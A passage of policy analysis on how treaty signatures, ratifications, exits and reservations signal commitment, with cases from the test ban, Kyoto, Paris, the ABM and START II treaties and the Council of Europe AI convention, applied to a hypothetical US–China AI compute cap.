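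Reciprocity probably matters more than the signatures. Carter, Brezhnev and Reagan all made observance of SALT II depend on the other side's conduct. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban to match the United States and says it will test only if the Americans do. This gives each government a non-legal reason to hold back, but it also means that one test could lead to others. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief warned that any resumption of testing risked "triggering reciprocal tests and an arms race" (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). A false accusation of testing could have the same effect if the accuser believed it.

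Reciprocity depends on detection. Under all three treaties, the accusations concern things the other side could not measure well: encrypted telemetry and the design of one missile under SALT II, yields near 150 kilotons under the Threshold Test Ban, and explosions too small for the monitoring network to identify under the CTBT. Nobody accuses Russia or China of secretly testing a large weapon since 1996. Governments may comply where they expect to be caught and cheat where they don't, or they may comply throughout and face suspicion only where they cannot prove their compliance. The Soviet Union turned out to have complied with the yield limit, but the Chinese case is still unresolved.

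The CTBT signatures produced a monitoring network and an agreement among the five nuclear powers on what the treaty bans, neither of which would have come from reciprocity alone. The signatories built and paid for the network without waiting for the treaty to take effect. Without it, each government would have to rely on its own intelligence or a rival's word to learn of a test. The network makes a large secret test very risky, which probably reassures a rival more than the promise not to test.

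## Signing without the votes to ratify: the Kyoto Protocol

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, more than a year after the Senate had voted 95–0 against joining a treaty on such terms. It never ratified the protocol, and its emissions kept rising. The Senate also refused to approve the nuclear test ban, yet the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since. The main difference is that governments could comply with the test ban by continuing not to test, but complying with Kyoto meant changing how their economies used energy.

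### From the Senate vote to Bush's rejection

The protocol was an addition to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate had approved in 1992. In 1995 the convention's members agreed that only industrialised countries would take on new targets. According to *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010), this angered many senators, who felt that the Clinton administration was ignoring them.

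On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the final talks in Kyoto, the U.S. Senate adopted the non-binding Byrd–Hagel resolution (*S. Res. 98*, 1997). Senators declared that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that set new emissions limits for industrialised countries unless it also set limits for developing countries over the same period. They also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

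The Kyoto text did not meet the first condition, since it set no targets for China, India or other developing countries. The American target was average emissions 7% below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. The American delegation had held out for a return to the 1990 level until Vice President Al Gore arrived and told it to be more flexible.

Clinton's advisers then had to decide when to sign. In a February 1998 White House memo, *Signing Kyoto Protocol*, four of them warned that signing immediately would antagonise Senator Robert Byrd and could start a fight in the Senate too early. Some businesses wanted a delay to gain leverage over the emissions trading rules. The advisers recommended promising to sign but leaving the date open. They expected to sign without the most important developing countries, which were very unlikely to join in time.

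Argentina's president promised on 11 November 1998 to accept a binding target, and the United States signed the protocol the next day. Gore (1998), in *Statement by Vice President Gore on the United States' Signing of the Kyoto Protocol*, said that the signature "imposes no obligations on the United States". He added that the administration would not submit the protocol to the Senate without "meaningful participation" by key developing countries. He was right that signing did not bind the United States to its emissions target, but he omitted the interim obligation.

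Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate. By November 2000, his advisers were telling him that the United States was isolated on the question of developing countries and that the State Department saw no realistic chance of a breakthrough (Lipscomb, *Memos regarding "Signing Kyoto Protocol" and "Climate Change COP-6 Negotiations Issues"*). President George W. Bush rejected the protocol the following March. In *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig, and Roberts* (2001), he objected that it exempted 80% of the world and would damage the American economy, and he cited the Senate's 95–0 vote.

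Bush unsigned the Rome Statute through the Bolton letter of May 2002, but his government did not send the UN a formal notice about Kyoto. Eight days after the Bolton letter, a State Department official wrote to a campaign group that the United States would not take part in the protocol. Bradley notes that the official did not explain why the government had sent no formal notice.

### What other governments could see

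Foreign governments had plenty of warning before the signature that ratification was unlikely. It needed 67 Senate votes. Five senators had not voted on the resolution, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). Even if all five had supported Kyoto, 62 of the other 95 would have had to accept a treaty that did not meet the conditions they had voted for. The vote probably overstated the opposition, since a senator could back the conditions and still hope for a treaty that met them. But the day after the signing, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Endorses Treaty on Global Warming* (1998) reported that ratification had little chance.

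Some delegates still misjudged the Senate. Hovi and colleagues interviewed 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers about three explanations for what happened. One was that foreign delegations thought the Senate was bluffing. A German interviewee recalled a general belief that a determined president could override the Senate, and another said that parliaments pass resolutions all the time and governments ignore them. Interviewees gave the least support to the idea that Europeans preferred a strong treaty without the United States to a weak one with it. Several said that a treaty without the Americans had seemed barely worth having.

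The explanation with the most support, which also drew the harshest criticism, was that Clinton and Gore had given up on the Senate and wanted to look good on climate. Some interviewees insisted that both men cared about the problem, and one pointed out that at talks in The Hague in 2000 the administration was still seeking a weaker deal that the Senate might accept. The interviews took place in 2007 and 2008, when everyone knew the outcome, so they are better evidence of the range of views than of what most delegates believed in 1997.

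If the most popular explanation is even partly right, a hostile Senate can make a signature less informative by making it easier to give. A president who expects never to carry out a treaty can accept an ambitious target without defending its cost to companies and voters. A rival should therefore be wary of an unusually generous promise in a treaty that has no chance in the Senate.

Clinton's signature showed other governments that his administration wanted to stay in the negotiations. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1998) gave this as a reason for signing, because the rules on emissions trading were unfinished. But American emissions depended more on the Senate than on Clinton. Suppose the signature raised a foreign government's estimate that he wanted to ratify from 60% to 90%. If the Senate had a 5% chance of agreeing when asked, the chance of ratification would rise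 only from 3% to 4.5%.

### American emissions after the signature

The U.S. target under the Kyoto Protocol was 7% below 1990 emissions, which was 30% below the level forecast for 2010, according to *Climate Change* (1999), testimony from GAO, the auditing office of Congress. If 1990 emissions are 100, the target was 93 and the forecast about 133, so about 33 of the roughly 40 points to be cut were growth forecast after 1990.

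Policy hardly moved towards the target. In February 1998 the under secretary of state Stuart Eizenstat assured senators that the administration would not impose binding restrictions on business without their approval, according to the Washington Examiner's *Et Tu, Kyoto* (1998). That October, Congress barred the Environmental Protection Agency from issuing rules to implement the protocol, although GAO thought the agency could still use its powers under other laws. Congress also raised spending on climate programmes by 25%, to more than $1 billion, before the United States signed the protocol, but the programmes the president had proposed were mostly research, tax credits and voluntary schemes.

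American emissions rose 17% between 1990 and 2008, or 25% after adjusting for imports and exports, as Inside Climate News reported in *Rich Nations' Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods*. Any effect of the signature is hard to see in these figures.

### Did ratification reduce emissions?

The protocol took effect in February 2005, after Russia ratified it. Comparing the emissions of countries with and without targets runs into the screening problem. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, tried to avoid this problem by using membership of the International Criminal Court. Countries that joined the court were also more likely to accept Kyoto targets, but joining should not itself affect emissions. If emissions fell more in countries that joined, Kyoto is a plausible reason.

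Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto commitments cut domestic emissions by about 7%. But they found no reduction in carbon footprints, which count the emissions caused by everything a country consumes or invests in, including imports. If a German steel mill closes and its customers buy from China instead, German emissions fall but the German footprint does not. Economists call this carbon leakage. In related work, they found that the carbon contained in imports from countries without targets rose by about 8%.

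The 7% estimate depends on the court having no other connection with emissions. Governments that like international courts may also like green policies, so the estimate may include cuts they would have made without Kyoto. The finding on footprints is more discouraging, because the climate responds to total emissions wherever they occur. Inside Climate News reports a similar pattern in Europe, where emissions fell 6% between 1990 and 2008 but only 1% when imports are included. Some of the 6% came from the collapse of heavy industry in formerly communist countries, which began before Kyoto existed.

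### Canada ratifies and leaves

Canada ratified the protocol in December 2002 with a target of cutting emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. A Conservative government that disliked the target took office in 2006. Opposition parties passed a law in 2007 requiring the government to plan for compliance, but its plan fell well short of the target and the courts declined to intervene. By 2009 Canada's emissions were about 17% above their 1990 level.

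In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said that complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly for emissions credits from abroad. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the target period ended.

Under the protocol's compliance rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30% of it, in the next period. The penalty could work only on a country that stayed in and accepted another target, so Canada escaped it by leaving. Canada's ratification had also been a weaker signal than an American one would have been, because a Canadian cabinet can ratify a treaty without winning a binding vote in parliament. Ratification in 2002 gave other governments good evidence of what that cabinet wanted, but little assurance that later cabinets would keep the commitment.

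### The Paris Agreement without the Senate

The 2015 Paris Agreement let each country set its own emissions target and did not legally require it to meet that target. This helped President Obama join by executive action in 2016, without a Senate vote. He promised to cut American emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level.

President Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement on 4 November 2020, and President Biden rejoined on 19 February 2021 with a target of cutting emissions to 50–52% below the 2005 level by 2030, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Trump gave notice again when he returned to office, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. Obama had joined without going to the Senate, but other governments got a promise that each new president could drop or revive. This fits the finding that American executive agreements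 tend to end sooner than treaties.

Senate consent has not secured US membership of the parent convention either. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026 and will remain a party until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2026). Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate action* reports that no other country has announced that it wants to leave. US membership of the convention has lasted much longer than its membership of Paris, but the convention also asked for less. Its goal for the United States, a return to 1990 emissions by 2000, was voluntary.

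Rejoining the Paris Agreement will be harder after February 2027 because only members of the convention can belong to it, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) points out. A future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still be enough.

### Promises to change and promises to refrain

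Without new laws, the United States would have missed its Kyoto target by a wide margin, because power stations and cars would have gone on burning more fuel. Hovi and colleagues note that Senate procedure often requires 60 votes to pass such laws, so the opposition that blocked ratification also blocked compliance. Opposition to the test ban kept that treaty from taking effect, but a president could still comply with it by not testing.

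A promise to refrain can become a promise to change if the activity it limits keeps growing. The United States found SALT II easy to observe until it wanted more bombers, and most of the gap between Kyoto's target and forecast emissions came from growth. The same could happen much faster with the compute cap. If the largest training run today used 10^27 operations and runs grew fourfold each year, a ceiling of 10^28 would not constrain developers for about twenty months. One year after that, it would hold them to a quarter of the size they would otherwise have reached, and two years after, to a sixteenth. China could therefore learn very little about later compliance from compliance in the first twenty months.

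The cap also resembles the Kyoto target in that meeting it would probably take a law to restrain private companies. By contrast, only governments test nuclear weapons, so an American test needs a president's order. Requirements to test models before release or to report accidents are also closer to Kyoto, because someone has to start doing something new. A promise not to let AI systems launch nuclear weapons is closer to the test ban, because it only requires the government itself to refrain from doing something.

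Leakage could weaken the cap even if both countries ratified it. The cap covers training on American and Chinese territory, so an American company could rent a data centre in a third country and train above the ceiling there. China would see compliance inside the United States and still face the larger model. To close this gap, the negotiators would have to extend the cap to every training run by either country's companies, wherever the computers are.

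## Leaving a ratified treaty: the ABM Treaty

Even a ratified treaty may not last. The United States and the Soviet Union both ratified the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. Thirty years later, President George W. Bush withdrew the United States without accusing Russia of breaking the treaty and without asking Congress. He gave Russia six months' notice and a written explanation, neither of which a government owes when it abandons a treaty it has only signed.

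### A promise not to build defences

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) let each country defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and dismantled its system within months of deploying it. The treaty also banned both countries from defending their whole territory and from developing, testing or deploying interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

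Countries do not usually promise to stay open to attack. These two did so because a missile defence gives a rival a reason to build more missiles, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains. Suppose the Soviet Union had 1,000 warheads and feared that an American surprise attack would destroy 90% of them. The number it could still land on the United States would be

warheads × share that survive the attack × share that get past the defence

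With no American defence, 100 Soviet warheads (1,000 × 0.1 × 1) would get through, which is enough to deter an attack. If a defence stopped 80% of them, only 20 would get through, and the Soviet Union would need 5,000 warheads in total to get back to 100. The United States would then face five times as many warheads and would probably expand its own forces in response.

Each side's restraint therefore depended on the other's. A country that gave up missile defences while its rival built them could lose its ability to retaliate, just as a country that kept to the compute cap while its rival exceeded it could fall behind in AI.

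The treaty was easy to keep at first, because the missile defences of the 1970s were expensive and unreliable. It also remained in force after a serious breach. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, but the Soviet Union built one deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

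### The exit clause

Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration but let either country leave if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardised "its supreme interests". A country that wanted to leave had to give six months' notice and describe the events.

The condition about extraordinary events is less strict than it sounds, because the country that wants to leave decides whether it has met it. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) quotes the lawyer Abram Chayes making this point in 1972, the year of the treaty. In practice, the clause only required a government to explain why it was leaving. According to Helfer, most exit clauses don't require even that, though those in arms control treaties often do.

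### Notice in December 2001, exit in June 2002

Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 in diplomatic notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the notes. The extraordinary events they cited were the spread of weapons of mass destruction to other states and groups, some of them clearly willing to attack the United States, and the development of long-range missiles by several states. The notes described relations with Russia as cooperative.

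Critics doubted that these events required withdrawal. The Arms Control Association reported that Senator Jack Reed called the prohibited defences "mere concepts" still years away, and said terrorists were more likely to attack with planes or ships than with long-range missiles. He was probably right about terrorists, but the treaty was already an obstacle to testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002), it constrained the administration's programme most by barring both countries from adapting other missiles and radars, such as those built to stop aircraft, for use against long-range missiles.

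On 11 June 2002, House members led by Dennis Kucinich sued Bush, arguing that he needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to leave the treaty. The withdrawal took effect two days later. Judge John Bates dismissed the case that December. He held that the members had suffered no personal injury that would entitle them to sue, and that the dispute was a political question, at least while Congress as a body had not objected. The members decided not to appeal.

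In 1979, in the case about the defence treaty with Taiwan, an appeals court gave a practical argument for letting presidents end treaties without the Senate. It reasoned that if leaving required the Senate's consent, the country would have to stay in a treaty even when the president wanted to leave and the Senate vote fell one short of two-thirds. The Supreme Court later set that decision aside. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that presidents have no general power to end treaties alone and that a court could now decide the matter.

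Builders broke ground for interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, on 15 June 2002, two days after the treaty ended. Planning had continued during the notice period, but construction had to wait until it was over.

### The case that withdrawal did little harm

Russia's first response was mild. Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* reports that President Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia or endanger relations with the United States. The White House welcomed his statement the same day. But the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia abandoned START II, whose ratification it had tied to that treaty's survival.

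Cuts in nuclear weapons continued anyway. In May 2002, during the notice period, Bush and Putin signed a treaty that limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550. This is good evidence against the prediction that leaving the ABM Treaty would soon start a new arms race.

The American defence also stayed small. It grew to 44 interceptors, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at one site, although their location and purpose would have violated the treaty. They could stop only a tiny fraction of a Russian attack with 1,550 warheads.

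### The case that it drove new weapons programmes

In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new Russian weapons, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and said that Russia had developed them in response to the American withdrawal. The designs partly support his account, although governments have an interest in blaming rivals for their own weapons, and Soviet engineers had worked on glide vehicles in the 1980s. Ordinary missiles can already reach the United States, so spending heavily on a nuclear-powered cruise missile makes little sense unless Russia expects to have to get round a defence.

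Russian planners also had to consider what the American defence might become. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence for the whole country that would include interceptors in space. The ABM Treaty had prohibited both nationwide defences and space-based interceptors. Russia could not have known in 2002 that a president would order them, but the American withdrawal that year had made them legal.

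China never belonged to the treaty but benefited from it. In 2001, China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States. If American forces fired four interceptors at each warhead, 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads, which might be most of what China had left after a surprise attack. China has since put multiple warheads on some of its missiles and tested a glide vehicle that flew part of the way around the world. It now has more than 600 warheads, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

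The timing fits this explanation less well. As late as 2020, the Pentagon estimated China's arsenal in the low 200s of warheads, so most of the growth came nearly two decades after the withdrawal, when China was richer and its relations with Washington were much worse. American defences probably affected what kinds of weapons Russia and China built more than how many. Some of this buildup might have happened under the treaty too, since China was free to build as many missiles as it liked.

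### How three later agreements ended

Three other agreements between Washington and Moscow have ended since 2019, two by American withdrawal and one by expiry.

| Agreement | How it ended | Reason given | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | US withdrawal, June 2002 | Missile threats from other countries | Six months |
| INF Treaty | US withdrawal, August 2019 | Alleged Russian breach | Six months, but the US suspended the treaty at the start |
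| Open Skies | US withdrawal, November 2020 | Alleged Russian breaches | Six months |
| New START | Expiry, February 2026 | None needed | End date known for five years |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a cruise missile in that range. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania broke the treaty. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal and suspended its obligations at once, as international law allows after a material breach. Russia then suspended the treaty as well.

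An accusation of breach can therefore make a notice period much less valuable. Russia knew when the treaty would end, but the United States no longer considered itself bound during the notice period. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range above 500 kilometres on 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the withdrawal took effect.

The Open Skies Treaty let more than thirty countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration accused Russia of restricting flights, for instance over Kaliningrad, and gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020. Congress had passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before any such notice. Anderson and Vaddi (2020), in *When Can the President Withdraw From the Open Skies Treaty?*, had cautioned a month earlier that Trump might not feel bound by such limits, and he did not wait the 120 days. Russia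 left in December 2021, so American allies, which had stayed in the treaty, also lost their flights over Russia because of Washington's dispute with Moscow.

New START expired without either side withdrawing. The two governments had used its only extension option in 2021 to prolong it by five years, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which left inspections at a standstill, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States accused Russia of violating the inspection rules but never of exceeding those limits, according to ABC News' *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*.

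In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the limits for another year. Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", but no negotiations followed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Hours later Trump called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one (DW (2026)). That November he met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

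A rival learns different things depending on how a treaty ends. A government that withdraws must do so publicly and normally gives a reason, which others can check against its conduct. If it withdraws over an alleged breach, it is also accusing the other side, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the accusation is true or a pretext. When a treaty expires, everyone knows the date years ahead, but nobody has to decide or explain anything. The United States let New START lapse by not answering an offer.

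If the compute cap were ratified, the United States would thus have to follow a set procedure before leaving, and China would have six months to prepare. The cap as described does not require the departing country to give a reason, so China would get less explanation than Russia got in 2001. The six months' notice would also help China little if Washington accused it of cheating and suspended the cap the same day.

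### Why negotiators include a way out

Exit clauses are common in treaties. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) found that 70% of the agreements in a sample had withdrawal provisions and 19% had escape clauses, which excuse a party from some obligations without requiring it to leave. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or end date. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, which shows that withdrawal is an infrequent but regular part of treaty practice.

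Helfer argues that the option to leave a treaty works like insurance. Governments can join agreements they would otherwise avoid, or accept stricter terms, because they can leave if things go badly. Suppose the United States sees a 70% chance that it will gain 10 from the compute cap and a 30% chance that the cap will turn out badly, for example because a third country races ahead. If it could never leave, it would lose 40 in the bad case, and the expected value of joining would be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. If it could leave in time to limit the loss to 10, the expected value would be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. The United States would therefore sign only if the treaty allowed it to leave.

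The same clause makes the treaty less reliable for China. Helfer notes that states may use an easy exit whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and that partners who fear this will invest less in complying. A strict exit clause also discourages governments that are not serious from joining, which makes joining a better signal of commitment. Negotiators therefore have to weigh a larger or more ambitious agreement against a more dependable one.

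A longer notice period is one way to manage this. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) reports Koremenos's finding that longer notice periods are more common in treaties where each party is tempted to cheat while the others comply. The compute cap is such a treaty. Longer notice reduces what a government can gain by leaving suddenly, but it doesn't prevent secret cheating, and Helfer points out that a government able to cheat undetected has little reason to withdraw publicly.

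Withdrawal also harms a state's relations with its former treaty partners. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) compared how often countries ratified treaties with a state before and after it left a multilateral agreement. Its former partners ratified 7–8% fewer treaties with it afterwards, while other countries' behaviour did not change significantly, which makes a general loss of interest in treaties a less likely explanation for the drop. But the effect is modest, and a great power that expected a decisive lead in AI would probably not stay in a treaty to avoid it.

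Voters may not punish a president much for leaving a treaty either. *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* reports that 73% of Republicans supported leaving the INF Treaty, while 74% of Democrats opposed it. A Republican president who left was doing what most of the party's voters wanted.

One draft treaty against dangerous AI tries to keep the exit clause while removing most of the advantage of leaving. Its withdrawal clause, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, closely follows the ABM wording but requires twelve months' notice. During that year, the departing country must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. If the country cooperated, this would protect the remaining members far better than the ABM Treaty's six months' notice. But it would also remove most of the protection that the option to leave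 gives governments, which is what makes them willing to join. The draft would therefore appeal mainly to governments that think such AI would be a disaster for them even if they built it first.

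## Reservations and opt-outs, and the Council of Europe's AI convention

A government can often join a treaty without accepting every part of it, so a rival needs to know exactly what the government agreed to. The Council of Europe's convention on AI allows only one kind of reservation, but it leaves out national defence and most research, and it lets each government decide how strictly to regulate private companies. A rival can therefore learn almost nothing from the American signature about how the United States will develop its most powerful models.

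### What a reservation does, and what an objection does

Articles 19 to 23 of the Vienna Convention, in the text printed by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, set the rules for reservations. A state may make a reservation when it signs or ratifies a treaty unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty allows only other specified reservations, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. No court automatically checks whether a reservation meets these conditions, so the other states judge for themselves and can object in writing.

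Objecting to a reservation often changes very little. Suppose the United States ratifies the twenty-country compute cap with a reservation exempting models trained for its armed forces. If Japan accepts the reservation, or stays silent for twelve months, the treaty applies between the two countries without a cap on either country's military models. If France objects but still wants the treaty to apply, the cap does not cover military models between France and the United States, so France is in about the same position as Japan. South Korea could refuse to have the treaty in force with the United States at all, but then neither country would owe the other anything under it.

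A stricter rule might apply to a treaty like the compute cap. Under Article 20, a reservation needs every party's acceptance if only a few states negotiated the treaty and each joined on the understanding that all of them would apply the whole of it. Rivals that limit their compute only because the others do could plausibly claim this protection.

A reservation made at signature is also provisional. The state must confirm it when it ratifies, and can withdraw it at any time.

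Governments sometimes limit their obligations in a declaration rather than a reservation. This can make the limits harder to spot, though the label makes no legal difference. When the Commonwealth compiled states' human rights commitments, it found that some declarations were in effect reservations. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights treated a Swiss "interpretative declaration" on fair trials as a reservation, ruled it invalid and held Switzerland to the full obligation. A state that made a similar declaration under the compute cap would run less risk of such a ruling, because no court could hear the dispute unless the negotiators had provided for one.

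### Candour, or credit without obligation?

Some scholars see reservations as a sign of honesty, because a government that means to keep its promises says in advance which ones it will not make. Others think reservations let a government take credit for joining a treaty while avoiding the obligations that would change its conduct. Neumayer (2007), in *Qualified Ratification*, tested these views on six core human rights treaties, counting reservations, understandings and declarations together. Neumayer found that liberal democracies made more of them than other countries did, as would be expected if reservations reflect honesty.

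The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 but reserved the right to execute people for crimes committed before they turned 18, which the covenant forbids. Eleven European governments objected, but the United States kept the reservation, and such executions continued until the Supreme Court banned them in 2005. Iran ratified the same covenant in 1975 without reservations, and its later governments have executed people for crimes they committed as minors. The American reservation was a better guide to later conduct than Iran's unqualified ratification.

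Later research focuses more on what each provision demands. *Reserving Rights* (Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky, 2020) recorded reservations to ten human rights treaties paragraph by paragraph. It classed a provision as demanding if it was strong and precise and required domestic action, and roughly 40% of provisions met that definition. States were more likely to make reservations to these provisions, and the type of government or legal system did not explain the pattern by itself.

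*Avoiding Obligation*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, takes a less favorable view of governments. It argues that they enter reservations to human rights treaties simply to avoid obligations that would have consequences. It explains reservations by how much domestic law already restrains the government and how likely domestic courts are to enforce the treaty. McKibben and Western similarly argue in *‘Reserved Ratification’* that leaders use reservations to head off the legal and political challenges they foresee to their policies.

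These findings are easier to reconcile than the two views behind them. A government with independent courts has to expect that someone will hold it to a treaty, so it takes care to exclude obligations it does not want to meet, whereas a government that controls its courts can ratify the whole treaty and ignore it. A reservation can therefore be both an attempt to avoid one obligation and a sign that the government takes the others seriously.

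Suppose that 60% of sincere governments attach a reservation to the compute cap, but only 20% of insincere ones do. If China initially sees a 50% chance that the United States is sincere, an American reservation should raise its estimate to 75%, and an unqualified ratification should lower it to about 33%. But a reservation also means that the commitment covers less. If it exempted military models, China would have more reason to expect the United States to keep the cap on civilian models, but would also know that the United States wanted to be free to exceed it in military laboratories. That could easily worry a rival more than the higher estimate reassures it.

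Pressure from other governments may sometimes help persuade a state to withdraw a reservation. By 2014 states had objected 597 times to reservations to the nine core human rights treaties. Each objection after the first was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the chance of withdrawal, and a review by the treaty's committee with a rise of about 12 points. In 2011 Pakistan withdrew its reservation refusing to recognise the committee that monitors the covenant, after several governments had objected to it. These are correlations, and governments may be most willing to withdraw the reservations they need least. The evidence also comes from human rights treaties, whereas states in arms control tend to limit their obligations in other ways, such as exit clauses and conditions on ratification.

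### START II: ratified in Moscow, never in force

The presidents of the United States and Russia signed START II in January 1993. The treaty would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, which made up much of Russia's force. The US Senate approved it 87 to 4 in January 1996. The Russian parliament approved it only in April 2000, with conditions.

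The Russian law barred the government from exchanging ratification documents until the United States had ratified several agreements that the two sides had signed in September 1997. One extended the deadline for completing the cuts from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007. Others set out which defences against shorter-range missiles the ABM Treaty allowed and which former Soviet states now belonged to it. The law also treated an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as grounds for Russia to leave START II. President Clinton never sent the ABM agreements to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to abandon that treaty altogether.

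Russia had ratified START II in the everyday sense, but the treaty never bound either country because the two governments never exchanged ratification documents. Russia abandoned it in June 2002, as soon as the United States had left the ABM Treaty.

The conditions may have been candid, an attempt to win credit, or both. Russia had a real reason to link the treaties, because deep cuts would leave it with fewer missiles to get past any American defence. But its parliament acted ten days before a major conference on nuclear non-proliferation, so Russia could present itself as willing to disarm while leaving the next step to a US Senate that was unlikely to take it.

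In its conditions, Russia told Washington what it would do if the ABM Treaty ended, and it then did so. Russia kept its land-based missiles with multiple warheads, while the United States retired its 50 Peacekeeper missiles, each able to carry ten warheads, by 2005, though no treaty required it.

The Senate could attach a similar condition to the compute cap. For instance, it could consent only if the president withheld the American ratification documents until China had ratified a separate agreement on chip smuggling. The White House might announce that the Senate had approved the cap, but China should look for the exchange of ratification documents.

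### The AI convention: 21 signatories and one ratification

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the ten signatories that day.

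The convention had 21 signatories by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of ministers in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The count appears not to have changed since.

The convention is therefore not yet in force. Under its text (Council of Europe, 2024), five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. For example, a fifth ratification on 10 January 2027 would bring it into force on 1 May.

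The EU's 27 countries all belong to the Council of Europe, but they will not supply those three ratifications. EU governments decided that only the Union itself should become a party, because the convention largely overlaps with EU law, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) explains. Under the decision, member countries could still join later if the Union fails to get 27 votes in the body that will oversee the convention. That body will not settle its voting rules until the convention takes effect, so this route cannot help bring that about.

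The three must therefore come from the 19 members outside the EU. Fifteen of them have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, so this requirement is much easier to meet than the test ban treaty's, which calls for ratification by 44 named states. No single government can block the convention, so it could take effect while the United States remains only a signatory.

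### What the convention leaves out

Suppose an American company trains a large model, releases it to the public, and sells it to a federal benefits agency, an intelligence service and the air force. If the United States ratified the convention, its obligations would differ greatly across these activities.

| Activity | What the United States would owe |
|---|---|
| Training the model before release | Almost nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
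| Selling the model to the public | It must address the risks, but can choose how |
| Using it to decide benefit claims | The convention applies in full, including to a company acting for the agency |
| Using it to protect national security | No duty to apply the convention, though other international law still applies |
| Using it for national defence | Nothing, because defence is outside the convention |

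The research exemption matters most for a commitment like the compute cap. The convention does not cover research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", apart from risky testing, so a government could ratify it and still let its companies train models of any size. Once a company released such a model, its design would in principle have to comply, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024). This gives developers a reason to consider human rights during training, but it would not stop a laboratory from building a powerful model and keeping it for internal use.

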